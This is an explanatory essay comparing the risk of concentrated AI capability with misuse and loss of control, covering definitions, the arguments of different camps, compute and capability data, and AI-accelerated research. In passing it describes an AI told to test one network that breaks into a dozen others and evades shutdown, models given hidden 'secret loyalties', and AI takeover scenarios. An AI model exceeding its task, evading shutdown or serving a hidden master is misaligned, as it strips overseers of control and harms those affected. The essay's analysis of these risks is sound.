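# Concentration of AI capability as a risk, compared with misuse and loss of control

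## What do concentration, misuse and loss of control mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write software, answer expert-level science questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Only a few organisations can build the most capable ones. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts, lists the main inputs as computing power, data and engineering talent, and says all three are concentrated in a handful of firms in a handful of countries. Some people consider this concentration the greatest danger from AI. Others worry more about criminals, terrorists and hostile states using the technology, or about AI systems that nobody can control.

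*Concentration of AI capability* means that very few actors hold the strongest AI systems, or the resources to build and run them. *Misuse* means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological attacks or fraud. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot correct or stop the systems.

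### One question for each risk

Concentration concerns who holds the AI, misuse concerns what people do with it, and loss of control concerns whether the AI follows instructions. Suppose an AI system finds security flaws in software better than any human team. If one company has it and nobody else has anything close, capability is concentrated, even if the company has so far used it only to repair its own servers. If a criminal gang uses the system to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, that is misuse. If the company tells the system to test one network, but it breaks into a dozen others and evades every attempt to shut it down, the company has lost control of it.

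Concentration describes a situation, while misuse and loss of control describe something going wrong. AI capability can stay concentrated for years without hurting anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI might lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, argues that concentrated power does not establish a catastrophe by itself. Anyone who predicts one still has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The paper doesn't assume that spreading the technology widely is safe either.

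Misuse requires a person with a harmful aim, and often involves an AI system that works exactly as its makers intended. Making the system more obedient doesn't prevent misuse, because the instruction itself is harmful. The important quantity is *uplift*, the extra ability that AI gives a person beyond what other available tools provide. Researchers measure it by comparing people who work with an AI model against similar people who have, say, ordinary internet access. This comparison is easy to get wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that giving better answers to written questions with AI's help doesn't show that a person could do the work in a laboratory.

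The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". If an AI system ignores an instruction and its operator then switches it off, the operator has not lost control in this sense. In the extreme case, *AI takeover*, AI systems seize power for themselves. Bengio and colleagues also describe passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that human control withers. Asking whether the AI obeys is a poor test for passive loss of control, since every system involved may be doing as its users ask.

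### Models, weights and obedience

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A model that led the field two years ago may now be well behind and free to download. Claims that AI capability is concentrated are mostly about the frontier, and they can be true even when AI is very widely used. The United Nations panel estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Most of them use it on terms that a company sets and can change. Similarly, the panel says that countries that rely on foreign models gain access but lose practical control over standards and safeguards.

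A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an *open-weight model*. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

Bengio and colleagues use *alignment* broadly, to mean an AI system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, without specifying whose. In the narrow sense, which is more useful for comparing risks, an aligned system reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Alignment in this sense is a remedy for AI that disobeys, but it does little about misuse or concentration, because a perfectly aligned system controlled by a tyrant does what the tyrant wants. The people who appear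 to control a system may not be the ones who really do, because it may have a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition that someone put into it so that it serves that person's interests while seeming to work normally for everyone else.

An *intelligence explosion* is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. It could concentrate AI capability because the first organisation to reach it might pull far ahead of its competitors. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats this as a serious possibility, but says the explosion might never happen or might end soon enough for competitors to catch up.

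### Capability, markets, wealth and political power

Talk of "AI power" tends to run together four things that can come apart: concentrated capability, market dominance, concentrated wealth and concentrated political power.

Market dominance means a large share of sales, which a company can have without holding the strongest AI. The United Nations panel lists ASML, the European company whose machines print the most advanced chips, among the firms that hold 80% or more of a global market. ASML controls something that frontier developers need, but it trains no frontier models. Conversely, a military laboratory could own the best model in the world without selling anything.

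Wealth depends on who owns assets and receives income. Dominant firms can charge high prices, so their owners often grow rich, but wealth and access to AI can be distributed differently. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI systems widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit.

Political power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions that bind everyone else, without effective checks. This can happen without AI. Almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours. Most of those countries' governments have no frontier model.

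Concentrated capability leads to concentrated political power only after several further steps. The holder must first turn the AI into leverage, such as money, force, other people's dependence on a service, or influence over their beliefs. That leverage must then sway the institutions that make binding decisions, or be large enough to bypass them. The people who stand to lose must also fail to stop the holder. This condition is hard to meet because those people include officials, judges, voters, rival firms and foreign governments. 80,000 Hours ranks such concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but acknowledges that having very good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions".

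The profile names three ways a group might gain power, each of which could make the others easier. The group might seize an institution outright. The starkest example is an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a small group takes over a state using AI systems in place of the human supporters earlier plotters needed. It might also grow rich enough to influence governments or bypass them. Or it might interfere with other people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

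An older argument gives reason to expect the economic route to work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a firm that dominates its market has both a reason to seek political influence and the resources to get it. On his account, economic and political concentration therefore feed each other. This seems plausible for AI companies, but the argument is about firms in general, and according to the paper, research on concentration across the economy has not examined the layers of the AI industry.

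Having AI capability gives firms a modest kind of power. According to the United Nations panel, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so they make many decisions about safeguards, release and access that affect customers and governments. This gives them considerable influence over an important product, but far less power than ruling a country would, because a legislature can pass a law about the product.

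### When concentration becomes extreme

Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They consider AI-driven concentration of power an extreme risk when three conditions are met. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire economic, political, military or "epistemic" power, the last meaning control over what people know and believe. Second, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes "structurally entrenched" in a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

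A hypothetical company has AI somewhat better than its rivals', and its lead grows every year because the best model attracts the most customers, whose payments buy the most chips. Ministries, banks and the electricity grid come to run on the company's system. This is the acquisition of power, by the route that Stead and Hobbs call asymmetric software access. Here it happens gradually, but it could also happen fast, through an intelligence explosion, or suddenly, if someone hacked the systems or took them by force. At this point the company is very powerful, but the public hasn't lost anything yet.

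Then parliament proposes to break the company up. The owners warn that the tax office and the payment system may stop working if the bill passes. The bill fails, as does every later one. Meanwhile, AI has replaced most paid work, and people have lost the bargaining power that came with their jobs. Elections still take place but decide very little. This is both political and economic disempowerment. Disempowerment could also take the form of military coercion or the manipulation of information.

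*Entrenchment* is the process by which people in power make themselves very hard to remove. In the past, workers could strike, soldiers could refuse orders, and lieutenants could turn on a ruler or chief executive. In the invented country, a strike stops nothing because AI does the work, and the owners need few lieutenants. No competitor has a system good enough to replace the company's, and the civil servants who knew how to collect taxes without the company retired long ago.

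The case looks quite different if one part is missing. If the government could move to another supplier within a year, the blackmail would still be a scandal, but a temporary one. If the owners never used their leverage, the country would be alarmingly dependent on them but still a working democracy. The definition is less clear about scale. It refers to a majority of people without specifying the population, though Stead and Hobbs elsewhere describe the harm as global. A company that controlled one small country would presumably fall short, and a company on which most of the world's governments depended would qualify.

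The 80,000 Hours profile defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people having the power to make all of the important decisions about the future. Even seizing the most powerful government on Earth would not meet this standard, because no single institution makes all of those decisions today. The profile therefore treats a power grab over one institution as a step towards extreme concentration. Stead and Hobbs make permanence part of their definition, but the profile treats it as a likely consequence, because the people in charge would probably use their AI advantage to stay in power. The profile covers only cases in which humans hold the power, though it acknowledges that there is no clear line between those and cases in which AI systems do.

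### How lists of AI risks classify concentration

In many lists of AI risks, concentration means something much milder. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, presents the AI Risk Repository, which collects more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Misuse has its own domain, "Malicious Actors". AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones falls under a domain on the safety and failures of AI systems. Concentration is a subdomain of "Socioeconomic & Environmental", alongside job quality and the energy consumption of data centres.

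Its full title there is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The description begins with "AI-driven concentration of power and resources" among particular groups, especially those that own or can use powerful AI systems, and gives the harm as "inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality". The category therefore covers both political power and wealth. The description doesn't mention binding decisions, missing checks or permanence, so someone could accept all of it while thinking only of very rich shareholders.

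This affects the evidence, because experts have rated the category as it stands. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts using the repository's wording, so an expert who feared a lasting dictatorship and one who expected a wider gap between rich and poor were rating the same item. The categories also overlap, and Saeri and colleagues explain that the repository's compilers put each risk only under its most relevant heading. Malicious surveillance therefore comes under "Malicious Actors", even when a government can carry it out only because it has a near-monopoly on AI.

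Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. They include sections on labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks, but none on concentration of power. This may be partly because they narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and referred readers to the United Nations panel for broader concerns. The panel discusses concentration, treating political power separately from the high prices that dominant firms can charge, and warns that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability".

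## Why do some people think concentration is the greatest danger?

People who worry most about concentration fall into roughly three camps, and they differ over whom to fear.

Open-source advocates fear closed laboratories, meaning companies that keep their models' weights private. These advocates include Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, for his work on neural networks. They argue that if only a model's maker can inspect it, alter it or decide who may use it, everyone else depends on the maker's good behaviour. On this view, a law that let only approved companies build strong models would increase that dependence. Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher and teacher, made a similar case in a 2023 essay.

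Critics of corporate power, such as the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry, base their concern on the dominance a few firms already have. Their argument doesn't depend on forecasts about *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human.

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, fear that a small group will seize power. Those who seize it might equally be company executives, officials or a head of state. 80,000 Hours describes the same worry at length, but ranks AI takeover as its top problem. It still gives concentration high priority, partly because the field is small. It knew of a few dozen people working on the problem and, as of September 2025, one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

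### Sam Altman's two dangers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the worry much more prominent, though he doesn't fit any of these camps. He wrote in a spring 2026 post that he did not want AI power to become too concentrated and that it should be under democratic control, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, reports that Altman also described how fear of losing control of AI could lead to concentration. People who are terrified of losing control may feel that they must protect the world, he said, and conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic and favours stronger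 regulation.

Altman made his clearest statement in September, in a post quoted in Scribner (2026), *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. He wrote that AI progress "could go very badly" in two ways. Humans might lose control of AI, or AI might put enormous power in the hands of one person, company or country. If someone used a very powerful system "to impress their worldview onto everyone else", he wrote, the results could be "extremely dystopian". He called the way between the two dangers a "narrow middle path". He named the same two dangers again in a November podcast interview, covered by TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*.

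Altman therefore treats concentration as one of two main dangers and doesn't say it is the greater one. His August remark is a claim about how frightened people behave, and it could be true even if their fears are justified.

### What the speakers sell

Many of these speakers have a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI sells access to closed models. It released two open-weight models in 2025, but Wheatley notes that its most powerful models remain closed. Anthropic has released no open-weight models, and in July 2026 it declined to endorse them. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to release more open weights because, Wheatley reports, Chinese competitors might otherwise take their market share. Nvidia also sells the chips that run open models, and Hugging Face needs people to share models.

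Altman told government ministers in early September that OpenAI did "not want to be the only company" or to take all the value (Axios, 2026). He risks little by saying so, and it gives him a reply to rivals who want tighter control of the technology. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

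That is a good reason to give Altman's sincerity little weight either way. It doesn't settle whether concentration is dangerous, and some people who think it is, such as those at 80,000 Hours, don't sell AI models.

### The argument in five premises

Much of what the three camps believe fits into a single argument:

1. AI will do most of the work that gaining and holding power requires.
2. A few people will control the best AI.
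3. Existing checks on power depend on human cooperation.
4. People with unchecked power usually abuse it.
5. Power of this kind would be very hard to take back.

If all five are true, a few people could come to rule everyone else, treat them badly and stay in charge.

**AI will do most of the work.** Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince these people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. With enough capable AI systems, leaders could get the work done without convincing a large workforce. Earlier machines also shifted power. The printing press, for example, strengthened city merchants and weakened the church. But each machine replaced only a few kinds of labour, and AI could replace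 many kinds at once.

Nobody knows when AI could replace human workers. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations only by 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests the researchers had no settled view, and the survey predates today's models. However, the premise doesn't require full automation, because a group that wanted to run a state without much help would only need AI that could replace soldiers, analysts and administrators.

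**A few people will control the best AI.** Companies already use some models they haven't released to the public. An intelligence explosion could widen the gap between these companies and everyone else. 80,000 Hours adds that AI may also replace the staff of the leading organisations. A company with thousands of employees contains many people who might object to a plan or tell a journalist about it. If AI systems did nearly all of its work, perhaps only a handful of people would be able to object.

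Rulers need people to collect taxes, enforce laws and fight, and this limits what they can do without cooperation. Elected governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the government's revenue. Elections might continue, but they could come too rarely to matter if technology were changing very fast.

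This premise is only partly true, because some checks on power don't depend on ordinary people's labour. A foreign state or rival company with its own AI can resist a would-be ruler. Automation doesn't remove those checks as long as several actors have comparable systems, so the argument relies heavily on AI being controlled by a few.

**Unchecked power is usually abused.** According to 80,000 Hours, this is because people willing to seize power probably tend to have other bad traits, and because even well-meaning rulers will be tempted to break their promises once nobody can punish them. It cites the Khmer Rouge, which killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Even a kind ruler could do lasting harm by imposing one set of values on everyone. If the Romans or the Victorians had been able to make their moral views permanent, their blind spots would have become permanent too.

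80,000 Hours lists several reasons to doubt that concentrated power would be harmful. AI might create so much wealth that people with no political power would still live better than the richest do now. Autocrats repress people partly because they fear losing office, so a ruler who was certain to keep it would have less reason to censor or torture. Someone decent might also take power reluctantly, to stop a reckless race between developers. 80,000 Hours finds these points unpersuasive, but it calls its own specific arguments for harm more "brittle" than the intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong. History is an imperfect guide here, because past tyrants all depended on supporters and a ruler with advanced AI might not.

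**Concentration would be hard to reverse.** Besides the loss of strikes and mutinies as weapons, 80,000 Hours describes two ways dictatorships have ended that might not work in future. Dictators die, but AI systems running a government could go on applying a dead leader's values indefinitely. Foreign powers defeat or outlast dictatorships, but a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign rivals.

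### Which premises each camp needs

The camps can drop different parts of the argument, because they predict different harms.

| Premise | Open-source advocates | Critics of corporate power | People who fear a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the work | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| A few control the best AI | Needed | Needed, though market dominance would do | Needed |
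| Checks depend on cooperation | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Unchecked power is usually abused | Needed | Needed | Needed, unless losing a say in government is itself the harm |
| It is hard to reverse | Needed only for the worst cases | Not needed | Needed for lasting harm |

If most people got their news and advice from one company's AI assistant, the company could slant the answers in its own favour even while humans still did all the work of government. 80,000 Hours notes that this could happen without anyone planning it, if nobody thought carefully about how training had skewed the assistant. An open-source advocate can object to this without believing that AI will replace soldiers. Altman's fear that someone will impose a worldview on everyone else also doesn't depend on AI taking over most of the work from humans.

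A critic of corporate power needs to assume even less. A dominant firm can overcharge its customers or cut them off today, which is harmful even if a court breaks up the firm ten years later. But a harm that a court can undo is much less frightening than a permanent dictatorship. Relying on fewer premises makes the critics' case more secure, but it also makes it harder to argue that concentration is the *greatest* danger.

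People who fear a seizure of power have the opposite problem, because their argument needs all five premises to be true. Suppose each premise is 80% likely and independent of the others. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An argument that needs only control by a few and abuse has a 64% chance of being right, but its conclusion is milder. The premises aren't really independent, which makes the longer argument more likely to be right than 33%. If AI does most of the work and checks depend on human cooperation, it nearly follows that the result would be hard to reverse, so anyone who accepts the first two claims should give the third much more than 80%.

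Concentration is the greatest danger only if misuse and loss of control are less likely, less harmful or easier to recover from, and the five premises together don't show this. 80,000 Hours accepts much of the argument but still ranks AI takeover higher.

### What podcast guests argue

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied how people reach different conclusions about AI risk. They covered 491 of the 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and executives. The figures here come from the September 2026 revision of the study, which was first released in December 2025.

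Two AI models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke down each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and made the final decision. The models also filled in unstated premises that the arguments required. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

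Of those conclusions, 209 were about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. Of these, 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and 16 were neutral. The researchers then grouped the arguments by how each guest thought AI would or would not lead to catastrophe.

Seven speakers argued that concentrated AI power enables authoritarian control. They reasoned that a few organisations or states, or a single system, will come to hold powerful AI and use it for surveillance or their own narrow aims, and that this will give them an unprecedented ability to control whole populations, possibly forever. The argument contains three of the five premises: control by a few, abuse and the difficulty of reversing it. It leaves out the claims about work and cooperation, which explain why the usual resistance would fail.

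By comparison, 12 speakers argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity, and 10 that AI able to improve itself would escape human control. Three argued that AI would help malicious people cause a catastrophe. Another eight said the danger comes from human misuse and not from AI acting on its own. Koçak and colleagues count these eight among the optimists because they were playing down the threat from AI itself.

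By these numbers, concentration is an established worry among the guests, though not the most common one. The numbers don't measure how common the worry is among experts, because one interviewer chose the guests and the same person could make several of the arguments. The count of seven may also be too low. One of the students noticed that Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had predicted that AI and the internet would increase inequality and concentrate power. The models had classified this prediction as a premise of Ng's argument that debates about aligning very advanced AI are a distraction, so it did not appear as a separate conclusion.

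The researchers also looked for the underlying points on which optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed. On average, about 40% of these points concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. These figures cover the whole debate about existential risk, so they can't show what divides people over concentration in particular. But they suggest that people who rank the dangers differently often want the same things but disagree about what will happen.

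LeCun's interview shows how someone might come to see concentration as the greatest danger. He argued that people overstate the dangers of rogue superintelligence, AI-designed biological weapons and AI persuasion. Anyone who discounts those dangers will naturally rank concentration higher. But part of his case is dated, because he was talking about much weaker models than today's when he said that language models gave people who wanted to build biological weapons no meaningful help beyond search engines and libraries.

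Another of his premises is that AI breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no one can gain a lasting, decisive advantage. This seems to conflict with a fear of concentration, because closed laboratories are not much of a threat if breakthroughs always spread quickly. The two views are consistent if breakthroughs spread only while researchers can publish and share their work. In that case, the danger comes from secrecy or from laws that restrict sharing.

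### Power might stay distributed by default

LeCun's point about breakthroughs is part of a broader objection that power may stay spread out even without a special effort to keep it so. Power is fairly widely spread today, despite great inequality. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies. A small group would have to overcome a great many other people before it could make all the important decisions.

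80,000 Hours gives several reasons why the objection might be right. AI's abilities may level off in the areas that matter most for gaining power, such as persuasion, and there may be no intelligence explosion to give one developer a lasting lead. Competition could also spread strong AI widely. Developers can improve results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, instead of when they train it. If that became the main way to make progress, more companies might be able to afford to compete. One guest in the podcast study similarly argued that open source and competition keep AI developers at roughly the same level.

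People who stand to lose will also resist, including voters, journalists, campaign groups and most of today's rich and powerful. Finally, AI may be hard to trust. People who suspect that their systems are misaligned will use them less, and anyone planning a coup has to consider that the AI might act against them.

Altman told Axios in September that AI models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities". This is weak evidence because he sells them, but if he is right, AI's abilities in general are unlikely to have a low limit. Its ability to persuade could still have one, since people may already be quite good at resisting persuasion.

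Competition is a good defence against a single ruler but a weaker one against a small group. If three companies have equally good AI and nobody else comes close, they may restrain one another, or they may merge or agree to share the gains. Distrust of AI may also stop deterring plotters, who will have less to fear from their own systems as alignment improves.

The best reason for optimism seems to be that the people who would lose out would resist. 80,000 Hours replies that they can resist only if they understand what is happening and can act together. Companies and governments may hide what their systems can do. Someone with better AI could also lobby each member of a legislature separately, offering one money and another help with re-election. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this is the least studied part of its case, and that nobody yet knows how well such methods would work.

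Societies usually had decades to adapt to earlier powerful technologies. Passing a law or breaking up a company can take years, and an intelligence explosion might leave much less time. 80,000 Hours concludes that extreme concentration is "far from guaranteed" but likely enough to be very concerning, though it does not estimate the probability. The likelihood depends largely on how far ahead the leading developers are, and on whether others can catch up before the leaders make a temporary advantage permanent.

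## How concentrated is AI capability, and will the gap grow?

A few American companies have the strongest AI, and none is far ahead of the others. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. Concentration differs in other layers of the industry, because most of the companies that own the chips don't build the leading models.

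### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Developers train and run models on specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI measures this computing power in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same theoretical peak speed. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of the total.

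Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), virtually all the computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI use belongs to their cloud partners. Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX, which both develop competing models, so a company can lead on capability while depending on its rivals for the computing power it needs to keep that lead.

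Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
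| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6 million chips. If chips take three months to install, roughly 16 million were in operation at the time, and the five developers had a little under 40% of them. If installation takes six months, their share was about half. Smaller developers use some of the rest, as do systems with other purposes, such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

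The leaders' share of the world's computing power is probably rising. Epoch AI gives a simplified example in which Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's total triples each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's chip production allowed.

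More recent figures show the same trend. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling. The computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Revenue and use

Revenue is more concentrated than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

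Use is harder to measure. In July 2026, open-weight models from five Chinese companies were the five most heavily used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That ranking exaggerates their popularity, because most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through OpenRouter. But it suggests real competition to supply cheap AI that is good enough for routine work.

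### How far apart are the models?

Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The leaders were also close in the spring. In Epoch AI's May figures, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. Each score had a margin of error of several points, so their order means little.

Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Using its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

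Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, seems to have continued the existing trend, with Chinese companies still some months behind American ones, although some people thought the gap had vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites, a narrow skill, in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. According to *On Kimi K3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its preliminary and unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly where the trend for Chinese models would have put it. Kimi K3 also did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, though CAISI cautioned that this result came from a single test with 41 tasks.

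Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a similar margin. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The July figure comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Date of estimate | What the tests covered | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
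| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber capability (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

The figures in the table come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap keeps widening. On general capability, the gap grew by about a month between October and May. On AISI's cyber tests, it was between six and ten months in 2025 and has since shrunk.

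The true gap may be larger than most of these numbers, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, another LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but cope less well with unfamiliar problems. Clark has a commercial interest in this claim because Anthropic sells closed models, but the private tests give it some independent support.

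### Models that outsiders can't use

These comparisons mainly cover publicly available models. Companies also have models they keep to themselves or share with only a few customers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its cyber abilities. AISI tested a preview of Mythos in April 2026. It found that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing.

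Outsiders have no comparable measurements for most internal models, so the public figures probably understate how far the leading companies are ahead of everyone else. It is also hard to tell from these figures which of the leading companies is ahead. There are some hints about how much the companies use AI themselves. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

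### How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, observes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been within a few months of each other for about two years. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she argues that even a lead this short can become a huge gap in capability if progress speeds up. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, she thinks there is a good chance that a company with such a lead would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

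The gap in capability is the pace of progress multiplied by the lead time. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. At that pace, a three-month lead is a gap of 14 × ¼ = 3.5 points. If progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would be a gap of 140 × ¼ = 35 points.

In April 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about 3 points apart, and many customers would have struggled to tell which was better. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126, 33 points below OpenAI's best model in April 2026. A 35-point lead would be slightly larger than OpenAI's progress over those three years.

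The leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when A's research becomes ten times as fast. Over the next three months, A gains 35 points in capability. B, at the old pace, gains 3.5 points and reaches the level at which A's research sped up. B's research then speeds up too, but B stays 35 points behind, rather than 3.5, for as long as the fast progress lasts. If A runs out of improvements, B catches up three months later. A's advantage would then be temporary, unless A had used it to make itself hard to challenge.

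The calculation assumes that B always takes three months to reach A's level, but AI might also help B catch up. If B could work out and copy A's advances ten times as fast as before, its delay would shrink to about nine days and the gap would stay at 3.5 points. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI speeds up imitation as much as discovery, which is hard to predict. A company that keeps its best model secret gives its rivals much less to imitate, and Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally.

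### What the index leaves out

The index puts models from different years on one scale, but its points don't directly measure power, or even usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. Fable and Astra roughly tie on the index, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and Fable scored 17 percentage points higher. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

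The index also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a company can run. If two companies had equally capable models but one had ten times the computing power, that company could use far more copies for research.

Points also don't convert neatly into months. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind, but at 14 points a year, four months would be fewer than 5 points. This may be partly because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released a model that scored 159. The figure of 35 points is best taken as an illustration of how gaps grow, not a forecast.

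### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A runaway lead requires much faster progress, and some evidence now suggests that progress has sped up at one company, Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

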